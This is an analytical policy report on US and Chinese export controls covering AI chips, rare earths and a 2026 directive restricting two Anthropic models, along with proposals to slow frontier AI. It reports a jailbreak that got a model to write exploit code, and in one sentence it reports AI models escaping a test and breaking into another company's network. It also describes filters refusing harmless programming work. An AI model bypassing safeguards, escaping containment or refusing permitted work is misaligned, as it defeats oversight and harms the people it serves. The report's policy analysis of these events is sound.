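Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. This worst-case forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot may keep some access through licences or smaller data centres.

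Doubling the time between releases could set Moonshot back a little or a lot, depending on how much each release improves. This example assumes Moonshot is nine months behind, which is the American lead Parekh's newsletter gave in 2026. If each release brings the same improvement but takes twice as long, Moonshot will progress at half its old speed and be 15 months behind after a year, assuming the American companies keep their pace. If each release brings twice the improvement, Moonshot will be no further behind on release day, but its users will have an older model between releases, six months old on average instead of three.

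There is better evidence that Moonshot was already short of computing power before the rule. In July it stopped accepting new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model because it could not meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). After it released K3.1 Pro in October, some customers paying 199 yuan a month complained that a few complex tasks nearly used up their allowance.

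Export controls are only part of the reason for the shortage. *KIMI之殇* (01Founder, 2026) reports that daily AI use in China nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, to about 500 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Growth that fast could cause shortages in any country. Moonshot cut its price for software developers by about a third with K3.1 Pro, which suggests that the new model was cheaper to run. Still, Moonshot could have bought more Nvidia chips if American rules had allowed it.

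Moonshot may also have looked for banned chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company agreed to rent 32 of these servers there. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, they suggest a shortage serious enough to justify the legal risk and a source of computing power that the new rule does not affect.

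Some delays have causes besides chips. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026. According to The Business Times, one cause of the delay was that American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The new computing limits could push the release into 2027. The two problems are connected because distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that as chip controls tightened, the ways of using American models' output became more sophisticated. Estimates of how much the chip controls slowed Chinese AI will be too high if they leave out the simultaneous campaign against distillation.

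### Did repeated warnings pay for a Chinese alternative?

Critics of the controls can point to how well Chinese models perform despite them. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, close to the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That is one benchmark, and Opus 5.5 was not Anthropic's strongest model, so Chinese models could still have been several months behind. But the result makes it hard to argue that the controls had stopped Chinese progress.

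Chinese chipmakers have gained large customers too. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips. If these are from the new 950 series, they would have about as much processing power as 80,000 H200s, based on Huawei's published specifications. That would be enough to train a large model, although real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

Huawei probably cannot supply many customers on that scale. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026, while the House committee cited a forecast of only about 300,000 if memory remained scarce. On these figures, DeepSeek's order would equal between a quarter and half of Huawei's output, though it may involve a different chip. 01Founder finds that manufacturing, memory and packaging still limit domestic supply.

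The controls directed money to Chinese chipmakers. Before the H20 ban, Nvidia had expected to sell about $8 billion of the chips in one quarter, and the ban freed some of that spending for Huawei and its competitors. But a permanent ban in 2022 would also have sent them customers, probably sooner. Selling the A800, H800 and H20 gave Chinese developers a reason to keep using Nvidia, which may have slowed their switch to Chinese chips.

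The warnings and reversals gave Chinese companies reason to expect that their supply of American chips would not last, but left them enough Nvidia chips to keep developing models while domestic chips improved. They also gave Beijing a good argument for refusing the H200. But Chinese leaders had wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022 and would have supported Huawei anyway.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger for a shortage of computing power in China than for the successful replacement of Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Moonshot turned away paying customers in July, and Beijing allowed some H200 purchases despite wanting companies to buy Chinese chips. The shortage may not last, because Huawei is growing. The remote-access rule will matter most if it cuts Chinese developers off from rented Nvidia chips before Huawei can make enough of its own. It will matter much less if licences,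 small data centres or smuggled servers keep those developers supplied until then.

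## Rare earths: Chinese restrictions in 2010 and the exchange of controls in 2025

China can also restrict what its rivals buy. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and other products. In 2010 it cut exports sharply, and some prices abroad rose more than tenfold. In October 2025, ten days after a new American export rule, it announced much wider controls. It suspended them about four weeks later as part of a truce.

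### Why refining matters more than mining

The 17 rare earths have similar chemistry and unusual magnetic, optical and catalytic properties. Neodymium goes into the strong permanent magnets in electric cars and wind turbines, often with some dysprosium or terbium. Erbium amplifies signals in fibre-optic cables, and cerium helps clean car exhaust. Products usually need only small amounts of rare earths, but these are hard to replace. An electric car can use ordinary ferrite magnets, for example, but its motor will be about 30 per cent heavier.

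Most rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but they are hard to process after mining. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* that ores contain several rare earths mixed together, and separating such similar elements takes many costly steps and produces toxic waste. Many ores also contain radioactive thorium. As plants in France, Japan and the United States closed, China took over with cheap labour, lax environmental rules and state support. Its share of world output rose from 27 per cent in 1990 to over 90 per cent by 2008.

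*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts China's current share of rare-earth mining at 69 per cent and of processing at 90 per cent. A country that opens a mine but has no refinery may therefore still have to send its ore to China.

### The 2010 quotas

China reduced its rare earth export quota by about 12 per cent a year from 2005 to 2009. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, saying it wanted to stop illegal mining and pollution. The quota for the whole year fell by 40 per cent, from nearly 50,000 tonnes to about 30,000, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025).

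On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and China unofficially stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. The dispute made buyers more afraid of losing their supply, but it cannot explain the quota cut, which came two months earlier. China added export taxes and further quotas in 2011. By the middle of that year, prices of individual elements had risen by a factor of 10 to 45.

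Buyers had almost a year's warning from a draft Chinese policy in August 2009, which proposed cutting the annual quota and possibly banning exports of some elements. There is little sign that foreign companies acted on it. Alfaro and colleagues searched companies' calls with investors and found that mentions of rare earths rose steeply only around the 2010 price jump. Some companies may have stockpiled without telling investors, but most seem not to have taken the draft seriously. Once the shortage began, companies that held stocks kept them, fearing they could not buy more.

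The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2012. A WTO panel ruled against China in 2014, finding that the quotas served industrial policy rather than conservation. China removed the quotas in 2015.

### How foreign manufacturers responded

Alfaro and colleagues studied manufacturing industries in the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. They measured each industry's exposure by how much of each rare earth it used, directly or through its suppliers, giving more weight to elements that are hard to replace. They then compared how patenting and exports changed after 2010 in more and less exposed industries. They used a language model to search about 30,000 rare-earth patents for inventions that helped companies use the metals more efficiently or do without them.

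Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010. Toyota, for instance, patented an exhaust catalyst without cerium. Daesung Electric, a Korean company, redesigned a position sensor to work without rare-earth magnets and cited the price rise as its reason.

Exports from such an industry also grew by an extra 0.35 percentage points a year. This would leave them only about 3 per cent higher after nine years, but any increase is surprising when a key input had become so expensive. The effect was clearest in Japan and too small to distinguish from zero in the United States. Exposed industries in China, which could buy rare earths far more cheaply, showed no significant increase in either patents or exports.

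Many of the exposed industries make batteries, turbines and car parts, so they might have grown faster anyway as demand for electric cars and wind power increased. The researchers adjusted for subsidies, demand and each industry's overall patenting. They point out that the surge in rare-earth patents ended after 2015, when China lifted the quotas, although the shift to green technology continued. The restrictions are therefore a likely cause of the faster growth, but the data cannot separate the effect of the quotas from that of the Japanese embargo, which showed that China might cut off a customer for political reasons.

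In the researchers' model of world trade, innovation eliminated almost all of the economic loss outside China. That result is less certain than the patent figures. The model compares economies before the restrictions with the same economies after they have finished adjusting, so it leaves out the losses during the adjustment.

### What remained of the dependence

Foreign companies learned to use rare earths more sparingly, but made much less progress in replacing Chinese supply. The Australian company Lynas began refining in Malaysia in 2013, but the Malaysian government had approved the plant in 2007, before the crisis. The Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's main source, reopened but soon closed when its owner went bankrupt. It restarted in 2018 with a Chinese mining company as a minority shareholder.

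Fifteen years after the quotas, China's share of rare earth mining had fallen to about 69 per cent, from 98 per cent in 2009. It had lost very little of its dominance in refining, where its share was still more than 91 per cent in 2024, and it met 98 per cent of European demand.

Lower prices probably explain much of this. Prices fell after 2011, mainly because China relaxed its restrictions, but also because manufacturers needed less of the metals. Using less protected manufacturers from the shortage, but it also made new mines and refineries less profitable. Once Chinese supplies were cheap again, few private buyers had a reason to pay more for an alternative.

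### The exchange of autumn 2025

During the trade war of 2019 and 2020, China threatened to restrict rare earths but never did, as ChinaTalk's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* notes. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The two governments eased other measures over the summer, but China kept the licence requirement.

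| Date | Step | When it was to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | The United States extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates | Same day, with some sales allowed until 28 November |
| 9 October | China restricts rare-earth technology and the re-export of its rare earths | Same day |
| 9 October | China adds five more elements, production equipment, and battery and graphite items | 8 November |
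| 9 October | China extends its controls to foreign-made goods | 1 December |
| 10 October | President Trump threatens an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods | 1 November |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea | |
| 7–10 November | Both governments suspend their new controls for a year | |

The American measure was the Affiliates Rule. Previously, the Entity List restrictions, which can badly damage a company's sales, did not cover a listed company's subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security listed them too. A company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying. Under the Bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the restrictions apply automatically to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed organisations. Exporters have to investigate who owns their customers and can be liable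 even for an honest mistake.

China's October controls went considerably further than its April ones. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese permit before exporting certain magnets, components and chipmaking materials from one foreign country to another. The rule applied if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value, such as $1 of dysprosium in a $1,000 component. The ministry would generally refuse permits for military uses and decide case by case on items for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

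Another notice restricted the export of mining, refining and magnet-making technology. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* quotes an expert who thinks China wanted to keep this knowledge from leaking. The control targeted efforts to replace Chinese supply, since a country that cannot obtain Chinese expertise will need longer to build its own refineries. The Mountain Pass mine, for example, had help from its Chinese shareholder when it restarted.

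Neither Trump's tariff nor China's permit requirement for foreign-made goods took effect. China suspended its October controls one day before the second group of them was due to start. It also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept the April licence requirements.

### Did the Affiliates Rule provoke China?

The timing suggests that the American rule prompted China's controls, which China announced only ten days later. Notice 61 also contained a 50 per cent rule of its own, covering subsidiaries of companies on Chinese restricted lists. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) also identifies Chinese versions of two older American rules, including the foreign direct product rule.

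But ten days is very little time to write several detailed notices, and eight of those days were a public holiday in China. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* notes that China's export regulations already contained a power to control foreign-made goods, and that Notice 61 was its first practical use. The notice covered the same seven elements as the April licences, so officials were extending an existing system. Trump and Xi were also due to meet at the end of October, which gave Beijing a reason to strengthen its position whatever BIS did.

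Chinese officials had therefore probably drafted most of the controls before 29 September. The American rule may have determined when they announced them. It may also have prompted the 50 per cent clause, which is only a few words long and would have been easy to add.

Early drafting of the Chinese controls does not entirely exclude the American rule as a cause, because Beijing may have been preparing for it. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* says BIS had reportedly been working on the rule for months. The rule's docket number begins with 250509, which may mean that BIS opened the file on 9 May 2025. If Chinese officials heard about the rule that summer, they could have written their response during the notice interval. No public evidence shows whether they did.

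Events a year later suggest that China does not automatically retaliate against new American controls. In mid-November 2026 BIS published its remote-access rule for AI chips, which probably restricted China's leading AI companies more seriously. On 24 November China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China may still retaliate, but it evidently preferred to keep the truce then. In October 2025, by contrast, it had a summit to prepare for and new controls that were probably almost ready.

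### When the suspensions ran out

The one-year suspensions were due to end around 10 November 2026. On 23 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that he wanted time to see whether the two countries could reach "a bigger deal". He said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm products.

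On 9 November, BIS formally extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry did the same for the October controls that day, without further explanation. China also suspended for two more months its April 2025 ban on exports to 16 American organisations. Their suppliers must still apply for licences, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

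Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the tariff deal remained unfinished. In early December, all the suspensions and the April licensing requirements for seven rare earths were still in place, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

### A future date as a bargaining threat

A government that announces a restriction for a later date gives its rival a chance to prevent it by making a concession. The threat works only if the rival expects the restriction to hurt, believes the government will impose it, and trusts the government to drop it in return for a concession. China's threat was believable because it had restricted rare earths in 2010 and again in April 2025.

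The same delay also lets the rival prepare, which weakens the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer needs 12 months to replace a Chinese material and loses $10 million for every month without it. A sudden cutoff would cost it $120 million. If it had two months' notice and could buy three times as much as usual each month, its supply would last six months from the announcement. The cutoff would then cost it $60 million, so the threat would be worth half as much in negotiations.

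A government that only wants to deny its rival a technology should therefore give as little notice as possible. One that wants a concession has to announce the restriction and then allow time for talks. It must also be willing to cancel the restriction, whereas denial works best if the rival can never buy the technology again.

China's position in rare earths makes this conflict less severe. Building a refining industry takes many years, so two months' notice makes little difference. The April licences also limit stockpiling, because Chinese officials can see who is ordering the seven elements and refuse unusually large purchases. Chinese chipmakers faced no such limit when they bought Dutch machines in 2023.

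The dates in the October package fit a mixture of the two aims. The technology controls, which a foreign company could have defeated by quickly acquiring the know-how, began at once. The permit requirement for foreign-made goods was set to begin almost eight weeks later, which left time for a summit. But foreign companies also needed time to trace tiny amounts of Chinese material through their supply chains, which could also explain the delay.

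The United States loses more by suspending its rule, because Chinese affiliates have had more than a year to stock up. Some could escape the rule if their listed owners cut a 60 per cent stake to 49 per cent, although BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign that exporters should investigate. The rule may still be useful in trade talks, but it will probably stop fewer sales than it would have in 2025.

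Threats can also encourage substitution, as they did at the Chinese memory maker YMTC. ChinaTalk suggests that China wants to use its advantage before the United States can build an alternative. Suspending the controls may slow work on that alternative, because companies have less reason to pay for new refineries while Chinese supplies keep arriving. Cheap Chinese rare earths had much the same effect after 2015. But this time buyers have seen China restrict exports twice in one year, and the date when it may do so again is public.

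## The June 2026 directive on access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States applied an export control to an AI model for the first time. Its earlier AI controls had covered chips, and BIS had never enforced its one rule on models' trained parameters. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, without public notice, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and within hours Anthropic withdrew both models for all users.

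Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 refuses most requests that could help someone break into computer systems, so Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners that use it to defend software against attack.

### The order and its reversal

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain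 why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations from the Mythos 5 requirement | No customers | Some US organisations |
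| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | The public, from 1 July | Some US organisations, with others to follow |

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately. The US government had already used this kind of letter to restrict Nvidia's chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited: a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground fits the order well. For example, the regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones.

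It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but the model stays where it is. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government reply, that access might amount to releasing the technology because foreign developers could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But engineers can also reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, and the rules still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

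No court has settled the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government still appears to think it can issue such a directive again. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

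### How dangerous was the model?

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports each side's account of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the weaknesses minor.

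Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, the order did not deprive China of this technique. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in that result. But Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, also argued that the problem existed in other leading models.

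The case for the directive does not depend on this one jailbreak. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have much the same abilities. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) opposes the control but accepts that this could give a hostile user real advantages against banks and infrastructure.

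Tests in July suggest that denying access to the best closed models could withhold hacking capabilities that open-weight models did not match. British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model for this kind of work. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), describes the results. Given 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs code in web browsers, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about 20 times. It completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which makes this the right comparison for officials worried that those safeguards would fail.

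The lack of notice also had a purpose. Users can't stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's servers, but they can keep its outputs. With a month's warning, a hostile user could have used the model to search for weaknesses to exploit later, or collected its answers to train another model. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials were worried that a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos might copy it.

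That is a good argument for acting quickly against suspicious users, but a weaker one for an order that covered every foreigner and, in practice, every American. The exemptions of 26 June show that the department could restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations without lifting the whole control. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that it did not need their review. A review would have taken time, but the State and Defense departments might have asked what would happen to allies who were using the models to protect their networks.

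### What the United States lost

American security teams lost the models on the same evening as everyone else, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of their work. Stamos's group argued that this hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers could carry on with other tools, while a company that had built its checks around Fable 5 had to replace them at once.

Anthropic's foreign engineers also lost access. The rules do not count American citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, wherever they were born. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, but they overstate the effect when they conclude that the order locked most of them out. Still, Rozenshtein warned that a control of this kind could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The exemption for Anthropic's foreign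 employees came two weeks later and covered only Mythos 5.

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Five senators pointed out in an August letter that such refusals can send users to Chinese models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's network, and that company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work.

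The direct commercial loss was probably modest. The ban lasted 18 days, and Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* notes that Anthropic was subsidising the two models, which were expensive to run. The larger worry was that customers would stop trusting American suppliers. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," said Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank. After Washington lifted the order, customers still knew that it could withdraw the service within hours and without giving a reason.

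In return, Anthropic promised official testers earlier access to important new models, and promised the government faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for government research. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the company had been working with official testers for nearly two years. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It might have agreed regardless, because an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary reviews of new models, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that clashed with the department.

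### Releases within days of the order

On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model the next day. By the end of the month, Japan's Sakana was advertising Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the directive.

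The advertising was a response, but the models themselves were very unlikely to be. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so Z.AI must have finished nearly all the work before 12 June. It could have changed the release date, licence terms or publicity at short notice, though there is no good evidence that it moved the date. Rio had adapted Alibaba's Qwen, which takes far less work than training a model from scratch, but a city government is unlikely to have done even that in two days. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and five weeks is also too short to plan and train a model of its size.

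New investment would matter more than new rhetoric, but the evidence for it is weak. The senators wrote that the share price of an unnamed Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, probably Z.AI, roughly doubled after the order. A higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money for the next model. But investors were also reacting to a strong new product, so the order does not explain the whole rise. Chip controls also kept supplies short, so the company could not easily use more money to get more computing power.

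Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers, and that the fear of losing access to future American models was "a big advantage to open models". He is describing an announcement effect, since customers who regained access to American models in July might still prepare for another order. His argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about buyers' behavior that needs evidence from the months that followed.

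### Did customers switch to open-weight models?

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that open-weight models handled 31 per cent of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Comparing only those two weeks could easily make the directive seem responsible for much of the increase.

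But the shift was well under way before the order. Park, citing CNBC, reports that Chinese models had handled at least 30 per cent of business users' tokens on OpenRouter every week since early February, up from 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most popular models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week of the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) says that Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row by 22 November, so their lead began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before Lutnick's letter.

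The Chinese models' lead widened afterwards. In the second week of September, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens and American models 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). By the third week of November, the figures were 111.2 trillion and 19.2 trillion, although these seem to cover only the nine most popular models.

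Price explains much of this. Park lists DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5.00. The difference mattered more as developers began to use agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete one task. Agents sent 19 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79 per cent in November 2026. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) reports that Coinbase, Shopify and the start-up Lindy use Chinese models to save money.

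Closed models, most of them American, still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. If open-weight models handle 75 per cent of the tokens for 26 per cent of the money, a token from a closed model costs about eight and a half times as much on average. Customers are evidently willing to pay that for some of their work. OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider, which have the most to lose from another sudden withdrawal.

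Ramp's data on its business customers' spending provide evidence from outside OpenRouter. Among customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, according to an August report in Fortune (2026). Some of these customers may have been reacting to the order, but two figures six months apart don't show when the rise happened. Kimi K3, which attracted a lot of attention in July, may also have contributed.

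A loss of trust could also change what companies do without showing up in any of these figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company saves $1 million a year by using an American model, would lose $400,000 if Washington withdrew it, and could avoid that loss by keeping a second model ready for $20,000 a year. The backup is worth paying for if the company thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above 5 per cent a year. The company would still be better off keeping the American model even if it were sure of one withdrawal every year. Companies are therefore likely to respond to the directive by keeping a backup they rarely use. This costs American suppliers little at first, but it makes their customers quicker to leave when a competitor improves.

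### What other governments can afford

European politicians reacted within days. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. President Macron said European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

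Evidence that the directive led to new investment is harder to find. The European Commission published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the directive. The plan aimed for €422 billion in investment over ten years, but the Commission had not confirmed who would pay for it, and only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The French developer Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but these were public within four days of the directive and had probably started before it. The directive did not create these plans, though it may have helped politicians defend them.

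Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a smaller country can afford to keep its data at home, set its own rules and run existing models on computers it controls, but probably can't afford to train new models as good as the best American ones. The cost of training such models has been multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that matched the leaders today would face a bill 8 to 43 times as large in three years. The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such work.

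The directive has been compared to American control of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems, even though Europe was an ally and could use GPS throughout. The comparison is a good guide to how allies feel about depending on Washington. It is less useful for judging what they can do about it, because a navigation system remains useful for many years after a government has paid for it, while a leading AI model can fall behind within months.

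Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that allies adopt a cheaper mixture of negotiating guarantees of access, pooling computing power with their neighbours and keeping open-weight models ready as a backup. A guarantee would have been useful in June, when the department at first made no exception for any ally, though its value would depend on Washington's willingness to honour it in an emergency. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new ones, although it cannot take back models that governments have already downloaded.

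## Proposals for the United States to slow its own AI development

The June directive limited who could use American AI models. Between July and November 2026, employees of AI companies, two members of Congress and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to limit how fast American companies develop them. None of the proposals had become law by early December, though Anthropic had begun to apply a small part of its own.

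### The four proposals

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from late July, is the least demanding of these proposals. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatories from the leading AI companies. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work (Fortune, 2026), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

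The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developing it would become a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

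Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence may already cover some existing systems, because it would also ban AI with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might count as artificial general intelligence. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports.

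Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a slowdown but opposes a pause. In September he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he added an outline for legislation. Its most specific limit is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement.

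Also in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that the shared measure be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Companies could calculate perplexity easily, but two models with the same score can differ greatly in ability, because developers then train them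 in other ways, such as rewarding them for completing tasks.

| Proposal | What it would limit | When the limit would begin | Role of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | No date | Part of an international effort to develop tools |
| Sanders–Casar bill | All development of superintelligence, and other advanced AI until rules exist | Presumably when the bill became law | The US would seek international agreements but would not wait for them |
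| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger model in AI research for 60 to 90 days | After Congress passed a law, then again for each such model | The US would seek coordination and keep its export controls |
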